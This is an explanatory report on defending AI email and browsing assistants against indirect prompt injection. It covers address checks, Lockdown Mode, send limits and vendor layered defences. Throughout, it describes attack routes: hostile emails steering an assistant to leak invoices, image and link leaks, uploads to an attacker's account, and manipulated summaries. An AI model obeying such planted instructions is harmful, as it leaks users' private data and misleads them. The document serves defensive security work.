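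None of these rules checks what an email contains, so an approved supplier could still receive another customer's invoice. Information-flow labels can catch that mistake. The rules would also allow email to a supplier's account that an attacker had taken over.

Emails sent to the account's owner can also leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval. Those emails could include images from outside websites, which could leak data when the user opened the email. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a further sign-in. If an email leaked one of these links, an attacker could download the file.

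### Checking images and links

An email program can prevent image leaks by blocking all remote images, but this also hides product photos and charts. Links are harder to block because people need many of them.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the whole address, which also covers images:

1. The assistant proposes to open a web address or load an image.
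2. OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in an index of public pages. A crawler builds the index without access to users' conversations or accounts.
3. If the software finds a match, the assistant can open the address automatically.
4. Otherwise, the software tells the assistant to try another site or warns the user before anything opens.

A web address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's private data. If a hostile email makes the assistant put invoice details into a new address, that address won't be in the index of public addresses. OpenAI chose this method over a list of trusted sites partly because a trusted site may redirect visitors to an attacker's server. Trusted sites can also collect data themselves, as Google Forms did in the Superhuman attack.

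The check can interfere with ordinary work. If the supplier sends a tracking link unique to the owner's parcel, the link won't be in a public index, so the assistant can't open it without her.

OpenAI calls this safeguard Safe Url and also applies it to searches and page visits in deep research, the mode that ShadowLeak exploited. Any warning shows the user the information that would be sent and asks her to confirm. Neither of OpenAI's descriptions of Safe Url reports measurements of how well it works.

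Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement. Its author, a security researcher, had reported the image leak to OpenAI in 2023. He points out that an attacker can still learn a little from which public pages an assistant opens, and suggests stopping the assistant from opening the same page repeatedly in one session. Every OpenAI product also has to use the check, and he had found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version.

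Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude's web-fetching tool. Willison explains in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Claude could open only exact addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared in a page it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul used the permission to open links in fetched pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer through a chain of links on his own site. Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and it stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. This blocked the attack but also removed a useful ability, since people often want an assistant to follow links between pages.

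Microsoft blocked leaks through images after an outside researcher reported one, and later blocked certain untrusted links. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that Copilot Chat checks a site's reputation when the user clicks a link. Copilot also stopped removing links found in an answer's source material. A link copied exactly from an email contains no added private data, so an attacker can't easily use it to steal invoices. But if the stranger's email is among the sources for the owner's summary, his link to a fake login page could appear there, and a reputation check may miss a site he set up that morning.

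### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode removes most access to the live web instead of checking each address. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations, and in June the company began offering it for personal accounts. The restrictions are in OpenAI's software, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what changes:

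| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | A task this could break |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Checking a delivery's current status |
| Images in answers | May not appear | Comparing product photos |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | Writing a report from email and the web |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access | Running a program that fetches exchange rates |
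| File downloads | Off | Analysing a price list from a website, unless the user uploads it |

On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services and any app actions that conflict with its protections, so the owner may lose the summary of her unread mail as well as the reply.

Lockdown Mode leaves apps on in managed workspaces, where administrators decide which actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing actions that change data if an attacker might see the result. Sending email is one such action, because a misled assistant could write to the attacker. Reading through a trusted app is less risky because it is unlikely to send data to an attacker, although it can retrieve private data that an attack could then send out another way.

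Lockdown Mode doesn't stop a hostile email from influencing an answer. OpenAI says the mode should substantially reduce leaks but isn't guaranteed to prevent them all, and it gives no measurements of the effect. The mode doesn't cover Codex's network access. It also leaves memory unchanged, and users can turn the mode off for a single chat. Any private detail ChatGPT had saved from a user's email might then be available in that chat.

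A less restrictive design would allow live browsing until the assistant read private data, then block it for the rest of the conversation. The software would only need to record which tools had run. The owner could have the assistant research suppliers and then read her mail, but once it had read a supplier's email, it couldn't look up his website.

### Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features, such as network access for Codex. The label warns users but doesn't block anything. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, it means that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address a feature's risks, most commonly prompt injection. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's "Allow all actions" permission also carries elevated risk.

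The label doesn't give a probability of harm, so the owner can't use it to compare the risks of two features. OpenAI's standard warranties also don't cover labelled features, though the company may remove a label once it considers the risk reasonably mitigated. Microsoft likewise tells personal users of Copilot Cowork that they are responsible for what it does on their behalf. These warnings can help an owner decide whether to turn a feature on, but they don't protect her afterwards.

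### Limiting how much can leave

A program outside the model can count the assistant's emails and refuse to send more than a set number. *Proton Mail MCP*, the page for another Proton connector, describes a configuration file with rate limits and allowed recipients. An example from PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway for connectors, caps a mail-sending tool at 30 calls a minute.

That cap would stop an assistant stuck in a loop, but it still allows 1,800 emails an hour, and the stranger needs only one. To limit theft, the program has to count what an email contains. If *n* is the number of emails allowed in a day and *a* is the number of attachments allowed in each, at most *n* × *a* attachments can leave:

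| Invented daily limit | Most invoices that could leave as attachments |
|---|---|
| 200 emails with up to 10 attachments each | 2,000 |
| 20 emails with 1 attachment each | 20 |
| 2 emails to new recipients with 1 attachment each, and none to anyone else | 2 |

The program would also have to limit the length of an email and the size of each file, because the assistant could otherwise paste several invoices into the text or combine them in one file. Strict limits would block a legitimate request to send the accountant a year's invoices. The owner could set a higher limit for the accountant, or send that email herself.

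A volume limit works better against attacks that spread. If an attacker sent a message with instructions for the assistant to forward it to everyone in the address book, a limit of 20 emails a day would slow the spread and give the owner time to notice.

### Google's and Microsoft's layered defences

Large email providers combine limits on what leaves with attempts to recognise hostile text. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes the layers that Google had in April:

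| Layer | Type | How Google updates it |
|---|---|---|
| User confirmation, cleaning of web addresses, and rules on combining tools | Fixed rules | It changes a central configuration |
| Machine-learning defences | Trained classifiers | It retrains them on synthetic variants of new attacks |
| Defences based on language models | A model's judgment | It revises the model's instructions |
| Gemini's own resistance | A trained model | It trains Gemini to ignore instructions in outside data |

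Google can change the fixed rules fastest, because they don't require retraining. It can also block a known attack by matching patterns in the attack's text, although a reworded version may get through. Rules on combining tools could address the invoice theft more directly, for instance by stopping the assistant from sending mail after it opens financial files. Gavish doesn't list the combinations that Google restricts.

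Google tests its defences by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without each defence. These tests should show how much each one contributes, but Gavish publishes no attack success rates. The only percentage in the account, a 75% increase, concerns the production of synthetic data.

Microsoft describes a similar mix of defenses for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Classifiers look for injected instructions, actions that could send content out require the user's involvement, and Microsoft removes outbound channels that Copilot doesn't need. For Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's *Application card* calls approval the primary safety mechanism. Microsoft tested whether attackers could make Cowork email unintended recipients, but the card doesn't report the results.

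Since July, Microsoft has also tried to stop hostile emails before they reach an assistant. Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender, its email security product, would quarantine messages that it confidently identifies as prompt injections. The feature is on by default in plans that include it.

An organisation can also use a data loss prevention rule to keep Copilot from using external email. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) notes that this rule covers messages that have already arrived. The rule is the firmer of the two because it doesn't have to recognise an attack, but it would also stop Copilot from reading the supplier's question.

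### Exits that nobody has listed

A company can test whether a rule blocks a particular way of sending data out, but passing the test doesn't prove that there are no others. For example, the container channel that Check Point found in ChatGPT used a service for supplying software packages, which few people would have thought of as a way to send email.

An agent that can contact only permitted services can still leak data through them. Claude Cowork could contact only certain domains by default, but these included Anthropic's developer API. Willison describes how PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files there under an attacker's account. Similarly, in 2025 the default list of permitted domains for Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone could set up a page to record incoming requests.

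Ordinary office tools can carry data out too:

| Permitted action | How data could leave | Possible limit | Legitimate task it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a shared document | Everyone with access can read the new text | Block edits to files that outsiders can open | Updating an order sheet shared with the supplier |
| Creating a calendar event | Guests receive its title and description | Apply the recipient rule to guests | Inviting a new customer to a meeting |
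| Uploading to an approved service | The attacker may have an account there | Allow only the owner's account | Putting files in a client's account |
| Searching the web | The search company receives the query | Block searches once private mail is in context | Looking up the supplier's phone number |

OpenAI's advice to administrators suggests asking who could see the result of each action, which is a better test than a list of known ways data can leave. The same question applies to a calendar event or a feature that hasn't launched yet. It is harder to answer when actions combine. For example, Copilot Cowork's email went only to the user, but data leaked through an image that loaded when she opened it.

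### What the stranger can still do

Suppose the owner's assistant can reply only to people she has written to before and can't attach files. Her software also blocks remote images, live web access, and changes to calendars and shared documents. The stranger's request for the invoices now fails, even if the assistant tries to carry it out.

He can still affect the summary. The assistant might describe him as an important client, leave out the supplier's question, or report that the supplier has a new email address. If the owner believes the new address is the supplier's, she may send the next invoice there herself, and her assistant's limits don't apply to emails she sends.

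An attack of this kind doesn't need a way to send data out. There is evidence that people try it. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies that told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it first, though the count doesn't show how many users received biased answers.

The stranger could also get the assistant to put the wrong delivery date in its reply to the supplier, who is an approved recipient. If the assistant can file mail, it might move the supplier's next message to a folder the owner rarely opens.

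Ordinary software can make some of these tricks easier to spot. The email program could list every unread message beside the model's summary, with the sender's address and subject line taken directly from the mailbox. The owner would then see that the supplier had written, even if the summary left out his message, and that the news of the supplier's change of address had come from somebody else.
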